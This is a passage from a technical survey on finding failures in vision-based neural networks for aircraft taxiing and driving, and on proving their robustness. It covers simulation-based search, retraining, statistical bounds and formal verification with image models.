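which means that at some moment in the first 10 seconds the plane must come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then stay there until the 30-second run ends. They chose the starting positions so that a plane could always do this.

The researchers ran more than 4,000 random scenes. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and the plane left the runway in 9.1%. With that many independent runs, chance would move the first figure by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The error table recorded every run, including the successes. Because there were only six parameters, the researchers could look for causes by plotting the margin against each parameter.

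Plotted against distance, the margin was similar along most of the runway but fell to around −30 between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. At that margin the plane ended up more than 30 m from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, where both the centreline and the edge markings disappear in the simulated images.

The plot against time showed that TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers put down to dim light. Its poor performance between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky was harder to explain, because the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness could not be the cause, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time.

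When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the plane's own shadow appears in them shortly after noon and moves across the frame during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why the plane did better on cloudy afternoons. To test this, they wrote a new scenario with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, and varied only the time of day, using a Halton sequence to spread the times evenly. They ran it with shadows on and again with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The margin swung up and down throughout the afternoon when shadows were on, and these swings disappeared when they were off.

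The second experiment is much stronger evidence than the plots. In the error table, shadows always occur with the colour and angle of the afternoon sun, so the table alone can't separate their effects. Switching off the shadows changes only that one factor, which few tests on a real runway could do.

Replacing the network's estimates with the true offset and heading made every failing run succeed, which located the faulty component in a similar way. The swap traces every failure to perception, given TaxiNet's controller. A different controller might still have coped with some of the network's errors. The swap also can't show how TaxiNet's controller would respond to kinds of errors the network didn't make.

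### Retraining on the failures

The researchers next tried to repair the network by changing the training images, taking one image from each sampled scene. They kept the size of the training set and all training settings the same.

| Network | Source of the training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's settings | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | the test program, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
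| Halton | the test program, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | the test program, weighted towards weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

The biggest gain came from the generic network, which used no counterexamples. Its training images came from the same Scenic program that defined the tests, so the training conditions now matched the test conditions. This removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, for each cloud type separately, but did not fix the failure at the crossing.

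Half of the scenes used to retrain the specialised network started between 1,200 and 1,600 m, compared with a fifth before, and 35% started in the first 400 m, where the networks also had trouble. The plane now rarely left the runway at the crossing but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, the specialised network did worse than the other two retrained networks.

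If each network faced about 4,000 test runs, the difference between 82% and 83% is within the noise of the test, but the difference between 83% and 86% is not. However, the researchers describe one network of each kind, and training the same kind twice could easily give results a few points apart.

The cross-entropy sampler could have found the weak spots without anyone inspecting plots. The researchers ran it on the generic network for about 1,200 runs, starting from the general program. By the end, it assigned about 79% of the probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 m, 5% to the first 200 m, and about 1% to the rest of the runway. The generic network performed worst in the first three of these ranges.

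Using failures to improve an existing network was harder than finding them. The generic network initially met the requirement in 82% of runs. The researchers enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and trained it further. Extra images from the general program raised the success rate to 85%, images from the distribution learned by the cross-entropy sampler left it at 82%, and images of the crossing only lowered it to 73%. The drop probably reflects the trade-off already seen in the specialised network, which improved at the crossing but got worse on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues conclude that they could do no better this way than by training from scratch on a larger set.

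VerifAI has three ways to get the failures to add. It can pick them from the error table at random, pick a group of similar ones, or generate new ones using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failures vary most. Random picks give variety, which the TaxiNet result suggests is important.

Jain and colleagues also had mixed results. They retrained VGG-16 with counterexamples in place of half its training images. Accuracy on the counterexamples to the original network rose from 49–66% to 91–96%. When they ran the search again on the retrained networks, it found fewer failures, and accuracy was 80–92%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 98%. Retraining worked less well for their car detector, whose mean average precision rose from 65.9 to 72.8 on altered road scenes but fell from 99.4 to 84.7 on ordinary ones.

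### Searching scenes inside a car

The same method works for models that answer in words. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tests models that take a picture from a camera inside a car and report, for example, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or a baby is on board. The scene parameters include the driver's sex, height, weight and expression, the position of a phone, the lighting, the luggage, and the direction a child seat faces. A renderer makes a picture from these parameters, which also determine the correct answers.

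The tool uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random scenes and scores each by how many answers the model gets right, counting safety-related answers double. It then makes new scenes by changing single values (mutation) or mixing the values of two scenes (crossover), and keeps the lowest-scoring ones. A second score rewards scenes that differ from earlier ones, so that the search does not return the same failure many times.

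The researchers compared the tool with random scenes on three public models from 2025 and two BMW prototypes. A scene counted as a failure if at least one answer was wrong. For GPT-5-Chat, the failure rate was 88% with the search and 72% with random scenes. The rates were 60% and 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 67% and 37% for BMW's larger prototype. The small open model MoonDream2 failed on every scene with both methods. For more serious failures, where wrong answers were worth at least a fifth of the total score, Gemini's rate was 15.2% with the search and 1.5% with random scenes, which is the tenfold gain the researchers report.

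The tenfold gain measures how much more often the search finds failures than random sampling does. The 15.2% does not estimate how often the model would be wrong in traffic, because the algorithm chose those scenes for their similarity to earlier failures. The 1.5% is closer to a failure rate, though only for drivers and luggage in the proportions that the random sampler produced. When the models answered fixed questions, the search did not find more kinds of failure than random sampling. Both methods reached every group of similar failures for the three public models. The search had a clear advantage when the models had to describe the scene freely, reaching 86% of the groups for Gemini, compared with 24% for random scenes.

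### When the search finds nothing

Suppose that engineers fix TaxiNet until 4,000 new random runs all succeed. If the system fails in a share p of the scenes that the Scenic program produces, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this probability smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with the result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is

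p ≈ 3/n.

If n runs produce no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications from an operation, provided that n is above 30. For 4,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.075%, or one run in 1,333.

The limit applies only to the distribution the runs were drawn from. In the TaxiNet program, a third of the scenes had rain and none took place at night. The failure rate could be much higher with another mix of weather, and the 4,000 runs would set no limit on it without further calculation. The runs must also be new. If the engineers repeat the 4,000 scenes on which they found and fixed the earlier failures, a result with no failures shows only that the fixes work on those scenes.

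Even under the right distribution, a system with a low failure rate can still fail every time in rare conditions. Suppose that TaxiNet always failed when a run started within one particular 15-second period of the day, perhaps because of a reflection. That period makes up 0.035% of the 12 hours, so 4,000 random runs would miss it about one time in four. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in a million, engineers need 3 million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, these take nearly three years on a single machine that simulates in real time.

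The formula assumes that every run has the same chance p of hitting a failure, whatever happened before. An adaptive search breaks this assumption by design. Suppose TaxiNet's margin falls gently towards 7 am, where it reaches 0.2 m and stays positive, but drops sharply to −30 at a crossing a few metres wide. A search that follows low margins will concentrate on the early morning and may never visit the crossing. Its 4,000 successful runs would then contain many near-copies of one scene and almost no information about the rest of the space. Pedrielli and colleagues note more generally that adaptive methods find failures faster because they sample selectively, which is also why they support no conclusion when they find none.

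For the same reason, the share of runs that fail in an adaptive search does not estimate the system's failure rate. In the VerifAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. The plot's caption describes the runs as random samples, which would make the estimated failure rate about 3.8%, but the text describes a search guided by a score, in which case the 38 failures show only that the network can fail.

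Halton sequences lie in between. Their points don't cluster, but they aren't independent either, so the 3/n rule does not strictly hold. After the 15 runs described above, no gap between tested times is longer than 45 minutes. TaxiNet could still fail inside a gap if its margin can change fast enough, and the sequence does not measure how fast that is.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Testers can therefore divide their simulation budget between an adaptive search to find failures and a fresh set of independent runs to estimate how common they are.

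Part-X, an algorithm by Pedrielli and colleagues, divides the parameter space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process to the margins in each. If the model predicts with high confidence that the margin stays above zero throughout a region, the algorithm classifies that region as safe for now. If the model predicts with high confidence that the margin is below zero throughout, the algorithm marks the region as failing. Otherwise, it splits the region and runs more tests there. At the end, it estimates the share of the space that fails and the probability that a failure exists. Separate models also handle jumps in the margin better than a single model would.

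The accuracy of these estimates depends on the models. Part-X assumes that the margin is continuous within small neighbourhoods, so that a scene close to a tested one has a similar margin. A neural network can violate this assumption. In the desert road example, Inception-v3 missed the car at one point of the cube and found it at all the points around it. A model fitted only to the surrounding points would have classified the region as safe.

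## Verification: claims about every scene in a range

Even if every random run passes, neither the runs nor a model fitted to them can rule out a failure between the tested scenes. Engineers use the word "exhaustive" for three different alternatives: running every point of a grid, which supports no claim about the scenes between the points; running a grid and bounding how fast the result can change between its points; and proving that the requirement holds over the whole continuous range.

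### Running every point of a grid

When a parameter has only a few possible values, testing them all proves the result for the whole range. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) did this for whole-pixel shifts of an image and for square patches covering part of it. On their small images, testing every shift or every patch took 0.1 to 1.4 seconds.

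TaxiNet's space has one parameter of this kind, cloud type, which has six values, and five continuous parameters. With ten values for each of the five, the grid has 6 × 10⁵ = 600,000 points. At 30 seconds a run, a machine that simulates in real time would need 208 days to cover the grid. With twenty values for each, it would need 18 years.

More machines would shorten the wait but leave the gaps between grid points. Ten evenly spaced starting points from 0 to 2,000 m include 1,333 m and 1,556 m, with none between them. TaxiNet's worst stretch of runway, from about 1,350 to 1,500 m, falls in that gap, so the 600,000 runs could miss a failure that 4,000 random runs had found. A finer grid would have smaller gaps, but it could still miss failures. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a search that tries a million rotation angles between 0° and 90°. Even if a classifier is right at 30°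 and at 30.00009°, it may be wrong at some angle between the two.

### Bounding the change between grid points

A bound on the rate of change can close the gaps. The margin ρ has a Lipschitz constant L if, for any two scenes θ and θ′,

|ρ(θ) − ρ(θ′)| ≤ L · |θ − θ′|.

Suppose engineers know that the margin changes by at most L = 0.1 m for each minute the time of day changes. They run 10:00 and 10:10 and get margins of 1.0 and 0.8 m. The lowest value the margin could reach in between is the average of the two, minus half of L times the gap, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 m. Every time between 10:00 and 10:10 therefore passes without being run. If L were 0.3 m per minute, the lowest possible margin would be 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 m, and the engineers would have to run 10:05 as well. With several parameters, the number of runs grows quickly, because halving the spacing of five parameters multiplies it by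 32.

L is hard to find because a black-box simulator returns a result only for the scene it receives. The steepest change in the runs so far is only a lower bound on L, since the result may change more steeply between two scenes that nobody has compared. There may not even be a finite L. The image may change abruptly, for example, at the setting where X-Plane starts to draw rain. A controller that changes lanes below a fixed distance can also turn a tiny difference between two estimates into two different manoeuvres. Deriving a valid L requires formulas for every step from the scene to the margin, and a game engine doesn't supply them.

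### Placing an image model in front of the network

A proof over a continuous range also needs formulas, but they can be simpler than those in the simulator's renderer R. Researchers replace R with g, their own mathematical model of how an image forms.

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Verifiers mostly handle networks that alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Many verifiers compute upper and lower bounds layer by layer. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, they enclose its bent graph between straight lines. The final bounds therefore contain every output the network can produce on those input ranges, plus some that it can't. If every value within the bounds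 satisfies the condition, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier can split the input range and try each piece separately, since the bounds are tighter on small ranges.

Researchers build g only from operations that the verifier can bound, and feed its output into the network f. The combined network f(g(θ)) takes the scene parameters θ as input, and the pixels become an inner layer.

One could instead work out how far each pixel can vary and give the verifier those ranges, but this loses information about how the pixels vary together. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.6 + θ and 0.4 + θ, where θ is a change in brightness between −0.1 and 0.1. The network's score is the first pixel minus the second, and the requirement is that the score be positive. The first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0.5 =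 0, so the proof fails. But a score of 0 would require θ to be −0.1 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, and both pixels share the same θ. A verifier that keeps θ in its calculation gets (0.6 + θ) − (0.4 + θ) = 0.2 for every θ, so the proof succeeds.

Splitting the range of θ recovers part of the loss. If the verifier still bounds the pixels separately but handles θ from −0.1 to 0 and from 0 to 0.1 in turn, the lowest score in each half is 0.1. With four pieces, it is 0.15.

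### Changes to a photograph written as network layers

Mohapatra and colleagues measured this effect on real classifiers. They wrote changes of hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation as extra layers in front of a network. These layers can represent a hue change exactly, because each colour channel is a piecewise-linear function of hue, which a few ReLUs can compute. One of their networks had four layers of 256 neurons and recognised German traffic signs with 94% to 95% accuracy. The table shows the hue shift they could certify for it, out of a full circle of 360°, averaged over 200 images, each paired with a randomly chosen wrong label.

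| What the verifier received | Certified hue shift |
|---|---|
| One range of change shared by all pixels | 0.9° |
| A separate range for each pixel | 5.5° |
| The hue shift itself | 46° |
| The hue shift itself, with its range split into pieces | 139° |

A grid search found errors at an average shift of 143°, so there was little left to certify.

Rotation was harder to verify. Mohapatra and colleagues used verifiers that apply one set of linear bounds to all the images in a range, and they prove that such a certificate also covers every blend of those images. A wide range of angles can't be certified all at once, because a 1 tilted to the left blended with a 1 tilted to the right looks rather like an X. Without splitting the range, the traffic-sign network was certified for 0.04°. Splitting the range into half-degree intervals, and each interval into 100 parts, raised this to 31.5°, and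 the first errors appeared at about 33.4°. A small convolutional network for everyday photographs was certified for only 10.7°, while the search found errors at 30.8°. Whether that network makes errors between those two angles is unknown.

Airbus has tried the method on a prototype. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tested a network with about 8,000 ReLUs that classifies 32-by-32-pixel images as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. Their brightness layer adds the same number b to every pixel, as in the two-pixel example. They checked 1,145 correctly classified images under brightness changes combined with random noise. A classifier that withstands a large change also withstands a smaller one of the same kind, so they could skip 59% of the checks. They still ran the verifier 13,231 times, and the analysis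 timed out for 48 images despite a limit of 80 hours per image.

Changing the contrast multiplies the image by an unknown number. Their verifier could multiply an unknown by a fixed value but not by another unknown, so they built a separate network for each photograph and could not vary contrast and noise together. All these certificates cover only altered versions of particular photographs, not scenes in which something has moved.

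### Generators that stand in for the camera

To prove something about a moving aircraft, researchers need an image for every position it can reach. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to generate these images, using 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of runway. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from the training images. Their generator takes the plane's offset and heading as inputs, along with two numbers meant to account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

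The researchers simplified the problem heavily. The images shrank from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones, as *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) points out, and a smaller network of four layers with 256 neurons each replaced the first generator. The controller was a small taxiing network that reads these tiny images. The proof then went as follows:

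1. Divide the possible offsets (up to 11 m either way) and headings (up to 30° either way) into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, have the verifier find the smallest and largest steering angle the network can command on any image the generator can draw there.
3. From those angles, work out every cell the plane could be in at the next time step.
4. Follow these transitions to see which starting cells can lead off the runway.

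The result was a guarantee that the plane stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the runway's edges with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is under 10°, the plane reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

This does not conflict with the many failures that Fremont and colleagues found in TaxiNet. They tested a different network, which failed at a runway crossing and under particular light. Katz and colleagues used a stretch that began about 300 m down the runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. Their guarantee also covers only images the generator can produce. They calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest such image. Most were close, but the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so strictly the proof may not cover any of them. It would cover them if the verifier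 also allowed every generated image to change by that distance. Katz and colleagues list combining the generator with noise as future work.

They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because their first results showed that the generator often produced faulty images near the limits. The numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which runway conditions this excluded.

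*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses that weakness with an image model whose extra inputs are physical quantities with stated ranges, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a definite set of conditions. The conditions may change independently at every time step, which makes the proof harder but means it covers flickering light. The model is a small network, yet it reproduced unseen simulator images of the runway and a road scene more faithfully than the GANs. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, it scored 0.82 on colour road images, against 0.49 for a GAN with 130 times as many parameters.

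They tested their proof procedure on emergency braking in CARLA, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. The car starts up to 60 m from an obstacle at up to 30 m/s, and they divided these starting conditions into 10,000 cells.

| Image model and procedure | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, 2024 procedure | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, 2026 procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
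| Colour model, 2026 procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In many of these cells, perception makes no difference. The simulated car slows at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes released and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. At those rates, it stops in time without braking in about 3,770 cells. In about 3,310 others, it cannot stop in time from some starting points even with full braking. The network's estimate can determine the outcome in the remaining cells, roughly 2,900. These cells are much like the region of uncertainty in the 2017 braking study.

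Akinwande and colleagues settled 3,774 cells by calculating backwards from the collision, including all 2,669 that Cai, Fan and Bak had proved safe. The 3,774 total nearly matches 3,770, which suggests that the earlier proofs covered only cars that would have stopped anyway. The 2026 procedure proved another 2,762 cells safe, nearly all of those where perception matters, so the advance is bigger than the totals suggest. For the colour version, the totals overstate the progress. The researchers report that they resolved over 80% of the cells, but by the same count they resolved only a little over a third of those that test the network. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells.

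The colour result also depends on a replacement perception network with 98,000 parameters, which misjudged distances by 0.38 m on average. The benchmark's own network has 1.73 million parameters and an average error of 0.17 m. In about ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the small network and 10 with the large one.

### Cameras described by geometry

A generator learned from samples is not guaranteed to resemble the camera. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) raise this objection in *NNLander-VeriF* and instead derive their image model from camera geometry. They study a network that lands an aircraft. The image shows the left and right edges of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long as two lines, and each pixel is either black or white.

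Projecting a scene onto a camera image involves dividing by distance, which ReLU networks can't represent exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway line fall in the image. This change of coordinates includes the divisions, so a ReLU network with hand-set weights can do the rest, colouring every pixel on each line. They join this network to the controller and divide the possible positions into small regions. For each region they work out which control actions are safe, and a verifier checks that the controller can't choose any other. Their requirements include that the aircraft eventually touches down with zero pitch and never runs past the end of the runway.

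This model gives the exact position of the lines in the image, assuming an ideal lens and an aircraft that can pitch but not roll or turn. It omits grass, tyre marks, haze and the horizon, so the proof does not cover real photographs of a runway.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, start from a photograph and work out what the camera would have recorded from a slightly different pose. For a flat object such as a traffic sign, this can be calculated from geometry. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel in the middle column shows the point that used to lie f · tan ψ columns away, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a 1° turn gives a shift of 1.75 columns. The pixel's new value is a weighted average of the original pixels around that point.

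Each pixel's value is therefore a known function of ψ, and Durand and colleagues can calculate the function's Lipschitz constant. They sample a pixel's curve and fit straight lines close below it. Using the constant, they work out how far the curve could dip below the lines between samples, and lower the lines by that amount. They bound the curve from above in the same way. The verifier receives these lines as functions of ψ, so it keeps the link between pixels that mattered in the two-pixel example.

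Their certificates cover small movements. They certified 76% of the handwritten digit images for rotations of up to 1°, 25% for rotations of up to 5° and none at 10°. For a network that recognises traffic signs, they certified no image for rotations of up to 5° or shifts of up to 1 m. For a classifier for informing pilots whether the runway is visible, they certified 16% of the images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

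An image without a certificate is not a proven failure, though Durand and colleagues may be right to read these figures as weaknesses of the networks. Each pixel can still vary between its lower and upper lines independently of its neighbours, so the verifier may reject an image because of a combination of pixel values that no camera could record. On the traffic signs, 178 checks ran out of time. The certified share also depends on how the borders are filled. When the camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the old photograph, and the method fills it with black. On a set of everyday photographs, repeating the edge pixels instead raised the certified share from 34% to 42% for turns up to 2.5°. The proofs also assume that nothing blocks the view of the flat object.

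Durand and colleagues contrast their work with that of Hu and colleagues (2022 and 2024), who use smoothing to give probabilistic certificates for camera motion. A smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small camera movement can change the answer, apart from a small chance that the random copies misrepresented the true majority. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks too large for a verifier. However, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original network, and the method requires a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

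### Bounding every image of a reconstructed scene

Another approach keeps a detailed scene and bounds the renderer's output. According to *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), Habeeb and colleagues did this in 2024 for scenes made of triangles. For a range of camera positions, their method returns two images, one with the lowest value each pixel can take and one with the highest. The camera can move but not turn.

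Li and colleagues extended the idea to Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft coloured blobs and can be built from ordinary photographs. To draw an image, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image plane, sorts them by distance and blends their colours from front to back. Sorting loosens the bounds when the camera's position is uncertain, because several blobs could be the nearest. A bound that treats them all as nearest at once adds up their colours, and the pixel may come out white. Li and colleagues replaced the sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs, which gives the same image but tighter bounds. In an example with three blobs, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

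On full scenes the bounds are much looser. Li and colleagues measure the average gap between the upper and lower image, where 1.73 would mean a pixel could have any colour. For a toy bulldozer made of 57,000 blobs, a camera shift of 10 cm gave a gap of 0.85, compared with 0.31 among random samples. The calculation took 45 minutes for an 80-by-80-pixel image. For a garden with 524,000 blobs, the gap was 1.10, compared with 0.08 among samples. Dividing the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. Their method ran 2 to 14 times as fast as that of Habeeb and colleagues and can also handle rotation, but its average bounds were looser for larger movements.

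Li and colleagues attached no perception network, so they prove claims only about images. A verifier given only the two bounding images would lose the link between pixels, and with gaps this wide it could probably prove very little. They name that link and closed-loop verification as possible next steps.

### Simple models that allow proofs and realistic ones that don't

A proof about g applies to a camera only if g can produce the images the camera would record, or at least images on which the network behaves the same way. No one has shown that any of these models meets this condition. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera it replaces, and they trained the model on simulated images.

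A realistic simulator allows no proofs, but it is more useful for finding unexpected kinds of failure. The runway crossing and the plane's own shadow turned up in X-Plane, and neither could have appeared in an image model consisting of two white lines. A proof can only cover the kinds of variation that somebody wrote into g.

Within that variation, though, a proof rules out the small regions of failure that sampling tends to miss. It also requires researchers to state exactly which images it covers. It makes sense to search for failures in the realistic simulator, then use proofs to rule out any the search missed within variation that is already well understood, such as small changes in pose.

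The simulator can also test the image model. Katz and colleagues gave their taxiing network real X-Plane images and images generated by the model for the same positions. The errors in the network's estimates had a similar spread on both, and simulated runs from nine starting positions followed similar paths. Comparing the network's outputs is more informative than comparing pixels, because two images can differ in ways the network ignores. But this step tests only samples, so the complete argument is not exhaustive.

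Some researchers instead change the perception component to make it easier to prove correct. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) attributes the lack of global guarantees to the black-box nature of neural networks. It computes certified estimates of a camera's pose over all six coordinates, three for position and three for rotation. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) builds a physical model of image formation into a learned estimator so that its error has certified limits. That estimator locates a camera relative to one known flat target, so it might suit a marked landing pad but could not find the cars in a street.

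## Which parameters are varied, and how likely each value is

A search or a proof covers only the scenes in the semantic feature space. The people who define the space choose which parameters vary, which stay fixed and how likely each value is. If any of these choices is wrong, even a thorough search or a correct proof can be misleading.

### What stays fixed

Write the image as R(θ, ω). Earlier, ω stood for the random seed of a renderer. Here it includes everything that affects the image and that θ leaves out, such as the state of the road surface, dirt on the lens and the make of the camera. In a simulator, much of this has a single value, ω₀, because the program draws the same clean lens and the same asphalt every time. A complete search or a proof over Θ then establishes that

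for every θ in Θ, Φ(θ, f(R(θ, ω₀))) holds,

and leaves every other value of ω open.

A toy detector shows how much the choice of parameters can matter. It reports a car if an object is at least 1.5 times as bright as the road around it. In the simulator, cars reflect 60% of the light that falls on them and the dry road reflects 20%. The engineers vary the car's position and the light level b. The car's brightness is 0.6b and the road's is 0.2b, so the ratio is 3 whatever the position or light level. This proves that the detector reports the car in all of these infinitely many scenes.

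When it rains, the water reflects the sky into the camera, and the road looks like a surface that reflects 55% of the light. The ratio drops to 0.6/0.55, or about 1.09, and the detector misses the car at every position and light level. No search over position and light on the dry road could have predicted this failure, because the ratio there was twice the required value everywhere.

The engineers can fix the test by moving wetness from ω to θ. Suppose wetness w runs from 0 for a dry road to 1 for a soaked one, and the road reflects a fraction 0.2 + 0.35w of the light. The detector then works as long as 0.6/(0.2 + 0.35w) is at least 1.5, which holds up to about w = 0.57.

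An effect can appear without its own parameter, as the plane's shadow did in the TaxiNet tests, but only if the renderer draws it.

Engineers also remove parameters that seem not to matter. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) started from a clear scene in CARLA with the sun about 57° above the horizon. It changed one variable at a time, with the target object hidden to three degrees, and then studied the most influential weather parameters more finely. Changing one variable at a time saves many runs but, as in the tests of Jain and colleagues, can miss the effects of combinations. If the glare in the toy example appeared only under a low sun, a wet road tested with the sun at 57° would look harmless.

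### One misclassified car, varied nine ways

When a detector fails on a scene, engineers can look for the cause by changing some features and keeping the rest. Fremont and colleagues did this with a scene in which squeezeDet had detected one car as three, for a precision of 33.3%. They wrote nine Scenic programs, each varying different features of that scene, and generated 150 images from each.

| Row | What the program varied | Precision (%) |
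|---|---|---|
| 1 | car model and colour | 80.3 |
| 2 | background | 50.5 |
| 3 | position and angle, slightly | 62.8 |
| 4 | position, staying close to the camera | 53.1 |
| 5 | position anywhere, same apparent angle | 58.9 |
| 6 | position anywhere, any angle | 67.5 |
| 7 | background, model and colour | 61.3 |
| 8 | position, staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4 |
| 9 | model, staying close | 58.6 |

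Recall was at least 98.6% in every row, so the network almost always found the car and its errors were extra boxes.

The researchers ran the first three programs, then used the results to choose the others. They inferred from rows 1 to 3 that the model and colour mattered most and the background least. They also saw signs in rows 5 and 6 that the viewing angle mattered, and in rows 5 and 8 that the distance did. They concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the angle all contributed, but that the model mattered little for close cars.

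Going by the descriptions, rows 1 and 7 of the table differ only in the background, yet precision is 80.3% in one and 61.3% in the other. The background therefore made a difference of 19 points once the model and colour also varied, although it looked least important on its own. Perhaps the original spot on the map was easy for most cars and hard for this one. The smaller gaps are weaker evidence because the researchers gave no spread for them. They took a gap of 6.5 points (rows 5 and 8) as confirmation that closeness matters, and a gap of 5.5 points (rows 4 and 9) as a sign that the model hardly matters.

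This kind of diagnosis can only identify features that were varied. None of the nine descriptions mentions weather or time of day, although the researchers' library could set both. The game also fixed the shapes of its car models, so the researchers could not test whether, for example, the shape of the rear window caused the extra boxes.

They then tried to repair the network by replacing 400 of its 4,000 training images. Using general scenes of one car close to the camera raised precision on the ordinary test set from 82.9% to 87.4% but lowered recall from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using close cars at a shallow angle, which resemble the original failure more, raised precision only to 84.0%. Using cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the misclassified picture lowered it to 78.7%. The researchers suspect that the narrower sets made the network overfit, learning peculiarities of those images that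 don't carry over to others.

The best repair came from a broad description of the failure, though again the paper doesn't report the spread. In the experiment with overlapping cars, the ± on precision was between 2 and 6 points, so a gain of 4.5 points may be partly luck. The gain also doesn't prove the diagnosis, because nobody tried replacing the same 400 images with scenes chosen for varied backgrounds, which might have worked equally well.

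### Who writes the list

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts from nine companies in six countries. The experts' test scenarios came from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and automatic generation, each of which leaves something out.

Sorokin and Friedl took the features for the in-car camera tests from published use cases, and experts at BMW confirmed and refined them. The resulting list has 19 entries and does not include sunglasses. For example, the driver is happy or serious and wears a black or a white T-shirt, and the luggage is yellow or anthracite. The researchers chose values partly so that they could re-create the scenes in a real car, which is a good reason but has nothing to do with where the models fail. They acknowledge that their features may not capture dependencies, such as those between the driver's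 behaviour and the surroundings.

Crash reports contain situations that people did not think up, but they mostly record what went wrong for human drivers. People rarely crash because a vehicle behind some traffic cones is orange, so crash reports would probably not have led anyone to the failure that VerifAI found.

A simulator's settings provide a ready-made list of parameters to vary. In the car detector study, Fremont and colleagues built their library around the game's 13 car models and 14 types of weather. They also made all of X-Plane's many named values, which describe the state of the simulation, available to Scenic, so the six parameters in the TaxiNet study were the team's choice and not a limit of the software.

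Labels in existing image collections are another source, although they often lack the features that a scenario program would need. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents a tool that looks for groups of similar failures, criticises recent methods for concentrating on object attributes, such as colour and type, and overlooking the background. A tester whose list of features left out the background could not have found the 19-point difference between rows 1 and 7.

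Language models can propose features or write whole scenario programs, drawing on far more text than one team can read, but they also make mistakes. Chang and colleagues found that the remaining errors in their generated Scenic programs mostly involved complicated spatial relations or behaviours. Such errors can change which scenes a test covers without anyone intending it.

### What a parameter does in the simulator

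A simulator's "rain" setting may not produce visible rain at every nonzero value. In X-Plane, rain seemed to appear only above a setting of about 25%. Had the TaxiNet team sampled the setting evenly from 0 to 100%, about a quarter of the scenes recorded as rainy would have looked dry. If a network failed in 20% of scenes with visible rain and 2% of dry ones, its measured failure rate in rainy scenes would then have been 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2% = 15.5%.

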